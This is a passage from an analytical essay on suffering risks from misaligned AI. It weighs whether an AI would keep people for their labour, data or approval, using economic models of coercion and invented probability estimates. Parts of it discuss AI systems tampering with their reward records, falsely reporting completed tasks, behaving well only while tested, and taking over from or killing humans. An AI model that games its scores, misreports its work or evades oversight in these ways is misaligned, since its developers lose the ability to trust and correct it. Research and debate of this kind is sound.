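| Add someone who scores 10 | 6.4 | 70 |
| Keep only the person who scores 10 | 10 | 10 |

The AI can raise the total by adding anyone with a positive score. Adding someone raises the average only if they score above it, and the AI could raise it further by getting rid of everyone else. One person with a perfect score would be enough to maximize the average. That person might have a dreadful life, kept in a machine for the sake of the score, but the AI would have no reason to make a second.

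With limited resources, an AI that maximizes a total score may favor more people over better lives. Suppose it has 900 units of resources. A comfortable life takes 9 units and scores 9, while a cramped life takes 1 unit and scores 2. The AI could support 100 comfortable people for a total of 900, or 900 cramped people for a total of 1,800. It would choose the cramped lives because they produce more score per unit, much as a battery farmer uses cages to produce more with limited space.

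Meta's two engagement metrics are both averages, one over everyone in a test group and the other over only those who used a chatbot. The second can rise when people leave. If three people spend 60, 60 and 6 minutes with a chatbot, the average is 42 minutes, and if the third person stops using it, the average becomes 60. An AI that pursued either metric literally would have no reason to fill the galaxy with users. But a company usually makes money from its total number of customers and the total time they spend, so an AI that learned the company's real aim might be more dangerous than one that learned its metrics.

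### The approving creatures in AI 2027

The human-like creatures at the end of AI 2027 illustrate how an AI might still want approval when it no longer has any practical need for it. According to AI 2027, training gives an early AI "drives", tendencies that helped it do well on its tasks, such as presenting its results in the best possible light. By the time the creatures appear, nobody is left whose approval could help or hinder the AI, but the creatures' approval still satisfies some of its drives.

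The story doesn't specify which drives, but an obvious candidate is a liking for presenting results well, which requires an audience. Humans were that audience during training, but the AI later killed them and replaced them with better-suited creatures. So even if an AI's goal includes an approving audience, that audience need not be the people who originally approved, or even be human.

This story is fiction, and it does not show that training would produce such a drive or that the drive would survive so many changes. The AI also seems satisfied with having some of the creatures, which is much less dangerous than trying to have as many as possible.

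### Could the AI just fake the score?

An AI that wanted a high score might find it easier to change the record than to please anyone. If it could enter the score itself, it would have little reason to keep eight billion people approving of it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents involved in a hacking incident seemed mainly interested in how their scorer worked, rather than in stealing the answers.

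This objection succeeds if the AI's goal is the recorded number. Once the AI could write to the record, it would have no further use for people and might get rid of them so they couldn't change it back. The danger would be the AI's indifference to people, and the likely result would be extinction rather than prolonged suffering.

But faking the record would not satisfy an AI that wanted people to actually approve. A mother who wants her daughter to recover gains nothing by forging the hospital chart. The AI would judge the plan by its current goal and see that faking the record would not make anyone approve.

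A chatbot usually can't edit its own ratings, so the record and the approval go up and down together throughout its training, and the reward doesn't favour caring about one over the other. An AI with access to the computers that score it might sometimes get a high score by tampering. Training would reward it for caring about the record if nobody noticed, but developers who noticed and penalised tampering would push it towards goals that required a genuine response. Penalising tampering is probably still worth doing, because an AI that tampers with its scores is hard to control, but it would remove one of the reasons to expect that the AI would have no use for people.

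### Contented and mindless responders

An AI that needed real approval would still have no obvious reason to make anyone suffer. Contented people may approve more reliably than frightened ones, and they are less likely to revolt. Towell's list of ways to raise a happiness score includes stimulating people's pleasure centres and altering their memories so they believe they are happy, which would be grim but not painful.

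Engagement looks more threatening as a score, because fear and outrage can hold the attention of people as they are now. But an AI that could redesign people could make them find anything fascinating, and would then have less reason to frighten them. Even if misery were the best way to hold people's attention, it might not stay so for long, for the same reason that human labour might soon stop being useful.

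The AI might also prefer responders with no feelings. If any click counts as approval, a simple program can supply it. If the click has to come from a human body, an unconscious body that can still click might be enough. Whether either would satisfy the AI depends on how its goal defines a person, and ordinary training would never have tested that because all the responders were conscious people.

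The same objection applies to reported relief. An AI could make a creature that constantly reported relief and felt nothing. Even real relief doesn't require earlier suffering, since someone who wakes up with a false memory of a disaster may be very relieved to learn that it never happened. The AI would have to cause distress only if its goal required people's distress to actually fall.

| What the AI wants | Would faking the record satisfy it? | Could contented people supply it? | Could mindless responders supply it? |
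|---|---|---|---|
| A high number on record | Yes | No people needed | No people needed |
| Approving answers | No | Yes | Yes, if they count as people |
| Time spent engaged | No | Yes, especially after redesign | Yes, if they count as people |
| Work done by people | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Happiness that people feel | No | Yes | No |
| Real falls in distress | No | No | No |

Every goal except the first could give an AI a lasting use for people, or at least for something it counted as people. Only the last goal makes suffering unavoidable. Work done by people is the least certain case, because whether they would suffer depends on what makes them productive, as it does with workplace targets today. A goal could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale only if it also rewarded a total rather than an average and had no upper limit.

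These conditions are hard to meet, but a goal that met them could start as a good idea. Developers might score a therapy chatbot by how much better people felt at the end of each session than at the start, and add up the results for all its users. If they didn't count how people felt between sessions, the chatbot could raise its score by making them feel worse during that time. Such an AI would be a near miss, meaning its developers had given it a goal concerned with people's suffering but got an important part wrong.

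*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes precautions against this kind of mistake. The researchers trained a system on the behaviour of real users but did not reward it just for keeping people in the conversation. They also watched for signs of distress, and would have stopped the experiment if distress or complaints had risen. This monitoring protects users only while people can see the distress and can stop the experiment.

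## Whether useful people would suffer

An AI that needed people's labour, answers or approval could get them from contented people or miserable ones, just as a farmer can make a living from contented or miserable cows. The argument that use leads to suffering has three premises.

1. An AI uses people and controls the conditions they live in.
2. The conditions that serve the use best, after allowing for what they cost, include severe suffering.
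3. The AI has no other sufficient reason to pay for better conditions.

If all three premises hold, the AI will keep people in conditions that make them suffer severely. An AI might also treat people better because it cared about their welfare, feared punishment, or was offered something in return by a rival AI. If it cared nothing for welfare and had nobody to fear or bargain with, people would be protected only if treating them well happened to benefit it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the second premise.

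### Why an owner might look after people

In the 1920s, many people in China lived under warlords who taxed them heavily. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asks why most of the people ruled by one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed people and moved on.

A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. His victims learn not to produce much. If he settles down and keeps other thieves out, he gets more by taking only part of each harvest, because people then have a reason to plant the next one. He also gains by stopping anyone from killing or maiming them. Olson compares this "stationary bandit" to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk.

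Ranchers also send cattle to slaughter, and Olson makes clear that the bandit's self-interest guarantees his subjects little. As ruler, he raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less. If he receives a third of national income, he will spend a dollar on roads or policing only if it raises that income by at least three dollars. Spending a dollar to raise national income by two dollars would leave his subjects better off, but he would lose 33 cents. He would spend nothing to relieve misery that had no effect on income.

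In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies this reasoning to an AI that places no value on human welfare and wants the zinc people produce. If a government is able and willing to punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but people can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes little enough that they stay. If one AI rules everyone and is patient, it can still gain by taxing people instead of seizing everything.

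Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything this year, s what it can seize in each later year from people who have lost their reason to work, and T what it collects each year by taxing them. If next year's zinc is worth δ times as much to the AI as this year's, it prefers taxing when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, s = 10 and T = 40, δ must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this condition easily, because it has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

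But an AI can value future zinc almost as much as present zinc and still have no long-term interest in people. Suppose its δ is 0.99, but there is a 40% chance each year that robots will make human workers obsolete. Next year's tax is worth 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, times as much as this year's, so the AI does better by seizing everything now. If it knew exactly when the robots would be ready, it would tax people until the last year and then take everything. People would therefore need to remain useful to the AI. Olson makes a similar point about kings, whose subjects had good reason to wish them a long life because a ruler who doesn't expect to last behaves like a roving bandit.

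Thompson's bleakest case is an AI with only one chance to take anything. People could refuse to produce more than they need to survive, and an AI patient enough to wait for its zinc would then pay them in advance. In the model, this leaves people as well off as under free trade, and better off than under the patient tax collector. This result seems too good to be true. The likely reason for it is that the model gives the AI no way to force people to work, since an AI with that power would not need to pay in advance.

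Thompson discusses enslavement only briefly. He argues that a patient slave-owning AI would provide food, healthcare and education whenever they increased what it could extract, so its self-interest would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty". That is probably right, but self-interest would not protect them from cruelty that raises output. The model also measures how much zinc people lose, not how they feel. Whether self-interest would protect people's feelings as well as their bodies depends on how well unhappy people work.

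### Mood and output

In *Happiness and Productivity* (2015), Oswald, Proto and Sgroi tested whether cheering people up makes them more productive at piece-rate work. They showed some participants a comedy clip and gave others chocolate, drinks and fruit. The people they cheered up produced about 12% more. In another experiment, people who had recently suffered a bereavement or an illness in the family tended to produce less. More than 700 people took part in the four experiments, according to the University of Warwick.

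Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2024), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, looked for the same effect among telesales workers. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023) reports that they followed 1,793 people at 11 British Telecom call centres for six months and asked them each week how happy they had felt. Selling well might make people happy, rather than the reverse, so the researchers also used the weather, which affects mood but can't be affected by sales. Gloomy days lowered workers' mood most in buildings with many windows.

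Bellet and colleagues found that sales rose by about 12% for each extra point of happiness. The increase was closer to 20% for complex tasks such as negotiating, and smaller for simple order-taking. It came mainly from happier workers turning more of their calls into sales. The researchers found no effect on attendance or breaks.

These results are good evidence against the idea that misery is generally efficient, especially for work that involves dealing with people. But the experiments compared cheerful people with slightly less cheerful ones, all of whom could go home at night. They can't show whether terrifying people would raise output more than giving them chocolate, because no ethics committee would allow that comparison. The results also suggest a limit to what a selfish owner would give up for a worker's happiness. If a worker produces 100 units a year, the owner would give up at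 most 12 units to make them one point happier, and nothing for a further improvement that left output unchanged.

Hanson and Bostrom's disagreement about whether hard-working emulations would be happy depends on a similar question. In a passage that Sotala and Gloor quote, Bostrom imagines a worker as a runner on a steep treadmill, with a pounding heart and aching muscles: "your next break, which will also be your death, is due in 49 years". He argues that people seldom make their fullest effort, and that it can hurt when they do. Research on people working at an ordinary pace can't show whether an owner would find the last bit of effort worth the worker's pain.

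Sotala and Gloor object that Hanson's happy future depends on profit and well-being coinciding, and that he gives no reason to expect happiness if they don't. They also cite research on slum-dwellers, who were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect and took pleasure in their families and work. So people in terrible conditions don't necessarily have terrible lives. But being satisfied with your life is different from feeling good during the day, and people adapt to some changes more than others. The happiness gained from a marriage or a new job tends to fade, whereas people often never fully recover from disability or the death of a spouse.

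### When pain raises output

*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) distinguishes work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. The threat of pain can make someone dig faster, and an overseer can easily see whether they are digging. Threats work badly for pruning vines, because frightened people make mistakes and angry people may damage the plants on purpose. Owners who need careful work therefore tend to do better with rewards, including the prospect of freedom.

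A calculation with invented numbers shows how the balance shifts. Suppose that threats raise a worker's effort from 1 to 1.5 but lower their care from 1 to 0.5. If effort has a weight of a in a particular job, and care has the remaining weight, output is

100 × effortᵃ × care¹⁻ᵃ.

| Job | Weight of effort | Output with rewards | Output with threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging | 0.9 | 100 | 134 |
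| Mixed work | 0.5 | 100 | 87 |
| Pruning | 0.1 | 100 | 56 |

Threats raise output once the weight of effort exceeds about 0.63. An owner would also have to compare the cost of rewards with the cost of overseers. Fenoaltea's own model includes both costs.

His historical examples fit the pattern fairly well. In the late colonial mines of Potosí, forced workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pickmen at the seam were free. In the Colombian Chocó, where extracting the metal took more care than effort, slave miners gained their freedom at high rates. Ordinary plantation slaves in the American South could not hope to buy theirs. John McDonogh did let his slaves buy their freedom, but they were skilled craftsmen in his building firm. An earlier economist had mistaken him for a planter.

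Fenoaltea also compares how much property careless workers could damage. On a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements that one slave tended cost about five times as much as the slave. Even counting four dependants for each worker, that is about one slave's price per head. In the American South, the buildings, animals and equipment at risk were worth only about a quarter of an average slave's price per head. A datacentre technician is more like the slave tending vines than the one picking cotton, since one resentful technician might ruin equipment worth many times what they produce in a year. An AI would therefore have a good reason not to terrorise its technicians, but it might still terrorise people digging trenches.

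Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2009), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, explain why employers may use more force when they want harder work. In their model, an employer who wants effort pays a bonus when output is high. Force, which they call "guns", makes it harder for workers to refuse bad terms, so the employer can pay a smaller bonus. If the bonus is 10 units and guns halve it, they save the employer an average of 1.5 units on a worker who earns the bonus 30% of the time and 4.5 on a hard worker who earns it 90% of the time. Guns that cost 3 units per worker are worth buying only for hard workers.

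In the model, more productive employers coerce workers more, which leaves those workers worse off. A superintelligence could be the most productive employer in history. Coercion also lowers total welfare in the model, because it is an inefficient way of transferring wealth from workers to employers, but an AI that gave welfare no weight would ignore that loss.

Workers do better in the model if they have somewhere else to go. This may help explain why serfdom declined in Western Europe but grew in Eastern Europe after the Black Death made labour scarce. Western serfs had more opportunities in cities, while Western demand for Eastern farm goods made forced labour more valuable in the East. Thompson also finds, by a different route, that being able to leave protects people. They would lose this protection completely if one AI controlled everywhere they could live.

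### When people are cheap to replace

An owner who needs a productive workforce doesn't need any particular worker to last. If a worker can produce 50 units a year for 30 years at a bearable pace, or 90 units a year for five years at a pace that kills them, the owner's choice depends on what a replacement costs.

| Cost of a replacement | Yearly gain at the bearable pace | Yearly gain at the lethal pace |
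|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 |
| 60 | 48 | 78 |
| 240 | 42 | 42 |
| 600 | 30 | −30 |

If replacing a person costs less than 240 units, the owner does better by working people to death. An AI that took over tomorrow would find billions of adults already here, so the time and expense of raising a child to working age wouldn't protect them until the AI began to run short. The transatlantic slave trade, which took close to 12 million Africans into slavery according to Sotala and Gloor, gave owners a similar supply of adults whom somebody else had raised.

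Emulations would be even easier to replace, but this could work in their favour. The owner could save a copy of a worker after a good night's sleep and start again from it every morning. Bostrom's runner would be replaced before the forty-ninth year, because a fresh copy would run faster. A fresh copy might still have a terrible day, and there could be trillions of copies, but letting exhaustion build up over decades would be inefficient.

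Factory farming is the largest existing example of using animals that are cheap to replace. Farmers have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. Crowding can harm each animal while raising the shed's total output, and a farmer has little reason to treat a sick hen if a new one costs less than the vet. Hens don't need to concentrate or cooperate to lay eggs, so the comparison fits an AI that used people only for their bodies or simple responses better than one that used them for skilled work.

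Slavery is closer evidence in that its victims were human, but it may exaggerate the suffering that efficiency requires. Some slaveholders were sadists and many were racists, and an AI need not be either. Economists disagree about how efficient slavery was. Fogel and Engerman claimed in 1974 that slavery in the American South was efficient. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that force made people work harder but deny that this made slavery efficient, because they count the slaves' suffering as a loss. Slavery's effect on output matters more than its effect on total welfare for predicting what an indifferent AI would do.

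### Cheap supervision

Overseers used to be expensive, and software already does part of their job. In algorithmic management, a program assigns tasks, sets the pace or scores each worker. Luna similarly watches its San Francisco staff through the shop's cameras.

If an AI could watch every movement, it could punish carelessness as easily as idleness. Threats might then work in jobs where owners have so far had to rely on rewards. But surveillance would not stop fear from making people clumsy. Fenoaltea cites an estimate that, because of stress, no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles, despite their training.

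Close monitoring could also help workers. An AI that noticed someone beginning to strain their back could move them to lighter work before they were injured. Whether it did so would depend partly on who paid for the injury. The AI would have a reason to protect a worker who was expensive to replace. But if another worker was waiting and somebody else paid the medical bills, it could raise output by setting a pace that people could keep up for only a few years.

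### Could an AI remove the capacity to suffer?

An AI could also reduce suffering by changing people rather than their conditions. Drugs would probably be the quickest method for living humans, but drugs strong enough to remove misery might also make people slow or careless. Breeding people who suffered less would take generations. Emulations should be much easier to alter, because the AI could try thousands of changes on different copies and keep whichever worked best, though some trials might be horrible for the copies.

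The AI would have to do this research only once, however many people it went on to change. Suppose that developing a contented worker takes a billion units of output, and that contentment adds 0.01 units a year to what each worker produces. With a million workers, the AI would gain 10,000 units a year and need 100,000 years to recover the billion. With a trillion workers, it would gain 10 billion units a year and need about five weeks.

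The more people an AI uses, the stronger its reason to remove any suffering that lowers their output even slightly. This is a serious objection to the idea that useful people would suffer on an astronomical scale, because suffering on that scale would require a population large enough to make a cure worth developing.

The objection fails if suffering has no effect on output, since the AI would gain nothing from relieving it, however many workers it had. It also fails if relief takes more resources per person than it produces, as extra space or rest might, because the resources needed would grow as fast as the population. Farmers have spent decades breeding animals that grow faster and lay more eggs, but the industry's enormous size has given them little reason to breed animals that enjoy their lives.

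Suffering would be harder to remove if it were useful, as with the worker robots whose pain guides their behavior. Sotala and Gloor mention a theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive emotions encourage play and help people build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers, whether robots it designed or emulations it edited, might keep fear and have little use for joy.

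A sufficiently skilled AI could presumably remove most of the misery of pain while still letting it warn people of harm. But an AI that skilled might also be able to replace people altogether.

### Why the cost of relief can matter more than attitude

Suppose two AIs use people. The first gives no weight to their welfare, but it has a treatment for misery that uses 1 unit of resources per person and raises output by 2, so it treats everyone. The second would give up 5 units to spare a person a year of misery, but the only relief it knows of takes 20 and doesn't raise output, so it lets them suffer. People would be better off with the first AI, even though it doesn't care about them. A strong concern for welfare would outweigh these differences between the treatments, but neither AI has one.

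Severe suffering is most likely where individuals are easy to replace and cannot leave, their owner can get the effort it wants by force, and relieving their suffering would take more resources than it would bring in. These conditions don't always occur together.

| Case | Cheap to replace? | Would force raise output? | Free to leave? | Would relief pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre worker | Not very | Probably not | Yes | Partly |
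| Slave tending vines | Not very | Probably not | No | Often |
| Plantation field hand | Yes, while traders supplied more | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Battery hen | Yes | Not needed | No | Rarely |
| Living worker under a single AI | At first | For effort, less for care | No | Sometimes |
| Emulated worker under a single AI | Yes | Unknown | No | Unknown |

The two unknowns in the last row matter most for s-risks, because emulations could far outnumber living workers. Emulations would do mostly mental work, which usually needs care, so Fenoaltea's model gives some reason to expect that rewards would make them more productive than threats would. But his evidence comes from owners who could not undo the damage when a frightened worker made a mistake. An AI could delete the mistake, restore the worker from a saved copy and try a different threat.

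## How large and how likely the suffering could be

Suppose an AI forced all 8 billion or so people now alive to work in misery for a century, and replaced everyone who died. That would add up to about 8 × 10¹¹ person-years (years of one person's life). According to the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, about 117 billion people have been born since modern humans appeared. If they lived 20 years on average, the century of forced labour would equal about a third of all human life so far, which would be about 2.3 × 10¹² person-years.

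An average of 20 years is low because life expectancy at birth was only about ten years for most of human history, by the Population Reference Bureau's estimate. The bureau's table of births can be used to check the average roughly, since dividing births by the birth rate gives person-years. Between 8000 BCE and 1 CE, there were about 46 billion births, at a rate of 80 a year for every 1,000 people, which implies 46 billion ÷ 0.08, or 575 billion person-years. Doing the same for every period gives a total of a little over 2 trillion person-years, or about 18 years per birth. All these figures are uncertain, since no demographic data exist for more than 99% of the time humans have been on Earth.

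Sotala and Gloor's definition requires suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering so far, but gives no multiple. If a thousand times as much is enough, the AI would have to keep 8 billion people in misery for about 290,000 years, which is longer than the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed.

The definition covers all suffering on Earth, so including animals raises the threshold further. The number of land animals that farmers killed each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. If it rose steadily, farmers killed about 2 trillion animals over those 50 years. If each animal lived for four months, their lives add up to about 670 billion years. If a year of a farmed animal's life counts as much as a year of a human's, the 290,000 years becomes about 375,000.

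Counting wild animals could raise the baseline of past suffering far more. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), host Lucas Perry points out that animals had been fighting and dying for 500 million years before humans built a civilisation. Even if only 8 billion animals at a time could suffer, that period would contain 4 × 10¹⁸ animal-years. To exceed that a thousandfold, 8 billion people would have to suffer for 500 billion years, far longer than the Sun will last. On that baseline, no use of living people on Earth could be an s-risk.

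Person-years are a crude measure because they ignore how bad each year is. The comparison above measures years of misery against all past human life, including the good years. If severe suffering filled only a tenth of past life, the AI's victims would endure a thousand times as much of it in about 29,000 years instead of 290,000. For brain emulations, the count should use years of experience rather than calendar years, since an emulation running at a thousand times human speed could live through a thousand years of misery in one calendar year.

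### How the numbers could grow

Today's population is therefore too small to produce an s-risk within a few thousand years, but an AI might breed more people or copy their minds. The table shows how quickly different populations would reach 2.3 × 10¹⁵ person-years, a thousand times all human life so far.

| People used at once | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 8 billion | About 290,000 years |
| 800 billion | About 2,900 years |
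| 10¹⁵ | A little over two years |
| 10²⁵ | Less than a hundredth of a second |

The last row gives Bostrom's estimate, cited by Sotala and Gloor, of how many emulated human minds a single star could support. He starts from an estimate that computers powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, and assumes that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷, which gives 10²⁵ minds. The figure depends on engineering that nobody has attempted, on a guess about how much computation a brain does, and on emulations being conscious.

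The conclusion would hold even if the engineering assumptions and the guess about brains were badly wrong. If the figure is a billion times too high, one star could still support 10¹⁶ minds, which would reach the thousandfold mark in about three months. Sotala and Gloor also cite an estimate that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies.

Whether an AI would want such numbers depends on what it used people for. An AI that wanted labour would gain little by breeding human workers, because robots would multiply faster. Digital workers are a more serious possibility. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines rulers forcing astronomical numbers of digital beings to do the computational work of an intergalactic civilisation. It thinks this is unlikely to cause an s-risk if it is very easy to design minds that suffer little. An AI would also have reason to use emulated people only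 if they did the work better than software designed for it, which seems doubtful for most tasks.

An AI that does research on people has reason to use large numbers of them only while it has new questions to ask, because each extra test of the same question is worth less than the last. But if an AI maximises an uncapped total approval score rather than an average, the trillionth approving person adds as much as the first. This is the clearest incentive for filling a galaxy with people, and it would last as long as the AI had matter and energy left.

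### Breaking the probability into steps

People who study s-risks give very different estimates of how likely they are. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, while the Center on Long-Term Risk says the worst s-risks seem much less likely. They may not disagree as much as they appear to, since Sotala and Gloor's definition also covers a vast, mostly happy civilisation with a small miserable minority. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala said it was impossible to give a real probability estimate for s-risks, though he thought them plausible.

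We can at least separate the risk from the use of people into five conditions. A misaligned AI would have to gain control, and people would have to be useful to it. That use would have to last and cause severe suffering, and the AI would have to gain from increasing the number of victims. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of the five conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have been met.

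The values below are invented. Each entry in the last column uses the high value for its row and the low values for all other rows.

| Step | Low value | High value | Overall odds if only this step is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI gains control | 5% | 50% | 1 in 5 million |
| People are useful to it | 20% | 80% | 1 in 12.5 million |
| The use lasts | 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 500,000 |
| The use involves severe suffering | 10% | 50% | 1 in 10 million |
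| Numbers multiply | 2% | 40% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| All five | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 125 | |

The two overall results differ by a factor of 400,000, so neither is reliable as a forecast. The calculation is more useful for finding which disagreements matter. The public argument is mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of one at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. But raising the estimate for control from 5% to 50% makes this s-risk only ten times as likely. The estimate for whether the use would last makes a hundredfold difference, because I gave it the widest range of values. I chose that range because the replacement objection is strong for labour, weaker for data and weakest for a score, so a reasonable person could think lasting use almost impossible or fairly likely, depending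 on which kinds of goals they expect AIs to have.

The steps are also connected. If an AI keeps people for a very long time, the most likely explanation may be that its goal refers to them, and some such goals are better met with more people. Someone who accepts the low estimate for lasting use might therefore put the chance of multiplication, if the use did last, at 50% rather than 2%. That change alone raises the overall odds from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 2 million.

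People can still disagree widely about a risk after it is split into steps. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the risk of an AI takeover into a similar series of steps, and his reviewers' estimates differed by a factor of about a million. Using many steps can also make a risk look smaller than it is if people are too reluctant to give each step a high probability, or overlook other ways the same outcome could happen.

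Sotala and Gloor argue for assigning severe suffering a higher probability by citing the "Anna Karenina principle", which holds that many things must go right for a good result while a single failure can spoil it. Suppose a decent life has ten requirements, and an AI arranging people's lives for its own purposes has a 90% chance of meeting each. It would meet all ten only about 35% of the time. But missing one requirement might make a life lonely or dull rather than hellish, so the argument supports expecting unhappiness more than it supports expecting severe suffering.

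The Center on Long-Term Risk gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence of anything on this scale, and most intelligent agents have an incentive to shape the future towards goals other than suffering. The second reason is good evidence that an AI would not be cruel, but much weaker evidence that it would not cause suffering by using people as a means, since a farmer can cause suffering without wanting to. Sotala adds in the interview that history has no consistent global trend towards less suffering. For example, better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible. A few centuries of human history are a poor guide to what an AI would do, but they do not support the hope that more capable technology will reduce suffering by default.

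### Would an AI's goals involve people?

The main argument that people would not be useful to an AI starts from the enormous range of things it could want, such as paperclips, prime numbers or perfectly smooth spheres. Very few possible goals involve people, and most would leave an AI indifferent to suffering, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out. If training picked a goal at random, that goal would almost never require people.

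A version of the argument based on simplicity gives much more extreme figures. It assumes that every extra bit of information needed to describe a goal halves the chance that an AI will end up with it. If a goal involving conscious human minds takes 200 bits more to describe than one involving paperclips, it is about 10⁶⁰ times less likely. But the number of bits depends on the language of the description. Describing a human in terms of atoms takes a vast amount of information, whereas a model trained on human writing already has concepts such as "user" and "approval", and a goal that used them might take no more bits than one about paperclips.

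Developers train AIs on human writing, give them human tasks and reward them according to human judgments. When this goes wrong, the AI tends to learn something close to what its developers rewarded, which still involves people. Williams and colleagues' chatbot did this when it falsely told users that their bookings had gone through. We should therefore expect human-related goals to be far more common among real misaligned AIs than among all possible misaligned AIs.

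Human data and feedback make it more likely that an AI will develop a goal connected with people, but achieving that goal may not require any people or other conscious beings. For example, an AI that learned to value smiling faces might achieve its goal by making billions of microscopic smiley faces.

An AI could also find people useful when its goal has nothing to do with them. A paperclip maximiser might need workers before it had robots, or might study people to predict how they would resist it. Since this applies to many goals, people are fairly likely to be of some use. But most of these uses would end once the AI had robots and good models of people. The range of possible goals is therefore a better reason to expect people's usefulness to be temporary than to expect that they would never be useful.

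Most AI safety researchers worry about extinction, which is further evidence against lasting use, though not very strong evidence. Few of them have considered lasting use and rejected it, and even researchers who specialise in s-risks have concentrated on animals and artificial minds.

### Near misses

Alignment is an attempt to give an AI goals that concern people's welfare. An AI may have no interest in people if alignment fails completely, but if it almost succeeds, the AI may care a great deal about them in the wrong way.

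Progress in alignment could temporarily increase this danger. To use invented numbers, suppose crude methods produce a misaligned AI half the time, and 1% of those AIs have goals that concern people. The chance of getting a misaligned AI with such goals is then 0.5%. If better methods reduce misalignment to 20%, but half of the remaining failures concern people, the chance rises to 10%. If that proportion stayed the same, misalignment would have to fall below 1% before the danger was smaller than at the start. Extinction would probably have become less likely as methods improved, and most goals that concern people would not lead to severe suffering.

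Sotala and Gloor use a historical example to show how an AI might learn the wrong lesson from human values. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought avoiding the improper sexual dreams it might cause was more important than avoiding the pain. An AI that learned its values from the historical record might give too much weight to such beliefs. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a different mistake. An AI that cares about conscious minds but has a flawed idea of happiness could fill the universe with suffering minds, believing they were happy.

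An AI might also cause suffering in order to create happiness sooner. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that tries to maximize total happiness minus total suffering. One of Bostrom's estimates implies that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ a day. If designing a workforce that could not suffer took an extra day, the AI might decide to use one that could, because it counted the suffering as bad but the delay as worse. Sotala and Gloor have robots in mind, but the same calculation would apply to emulated people.

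### Reversed goals and the 1 in 30,000 estimate

The most extreme near miss is an AI whose goal is the exact opposite of what its developers intended. Suppose an AI contains an accurate measure of everything humans value, V, and is designed to maximise it. A misplaced minus sign would make it minimise V instead, and it would already have the information needed to create a world that people would consider worse than death. The same mistake in a paperclip maximiser would only make it destroy paperclips. Sotala and Gloor describe Yudkowsky's 2017 proposal never to give an AI a complete representation of human values, so that reversing its goal would not direct it towards the things people most want to avoid.

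*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a small-scale version of this mistake at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, using a reward for good ratings and a penalty for drifting too far from natural language. While reorganising the code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model continued to write fluent English. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, because raters had been told to give such text very low ratings. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

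Commenters in the forum thread *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* debated whether a similar bug could make a far more powerful AI cause suffering on an enormous scale. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, said his initial estimate would have been about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. Another commenter argued that developers would see the bad behaviour and switch the system off long before it could stop them. Kokotajlo then lowered his estimate to about 1 in 30,000, but he still worried that an AI might learn faster than expected or that the people in charge might be grossly negligent.

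The other commenter estimated a chance of less than one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. In that commenter's experience, a system with a reversed sign usually failed to learn anything. Someone else in the thread pointed out that a reversed goal would produce the worst possible world only if almost everything else about the AI worked perfectly. If its picture of human values was also wrong, the AI might just use people as fuel.

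One reassurance in the thread looks weaker now. A commenter said that an AI with a reversed goal could not hide it during training because learning to deceive takes time, but conceded that this might not apply if the AI already had its abilities when developers gave it a goal. The commenter thought AI was unlikely to develop that way. Developers now usually train a language model on enormous amounts of text before rewarding its behaviour, so it may already know a good deal about deception by then. Even so, a model that gave people the responses they hated most would be hard to miss in a brief test, unless it could recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

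Kokotajlo's informal estimate covers only reversed signs. An AI with a reversed goal would pursue people's suffering as an end in itself rather than use people as a means, so the estimate does not apply to the chance that an AI would keep people for their labour, data or approval. The therapy chatbot that scores points by making people feel worse between sessions could do so without a reversed sign, running code that works exactly as its developers intended.

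## Arguments for and against giving this risk priority

Few people work on s-risks, so anyone who joins or funds them has to decide which risks to tackle first. The case for prioritizing an advanced AI's use of people as a means has four premises.

1. Suffering of this kind would be among the worst possible outcomes on many moral views.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Work done now can make it less likely or less severe.
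4. That work does more good than the same effort would do against extinction or other s-risks.

Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, because the world has many other terrible and preventable dangers.

### Would it be worse than extinction?

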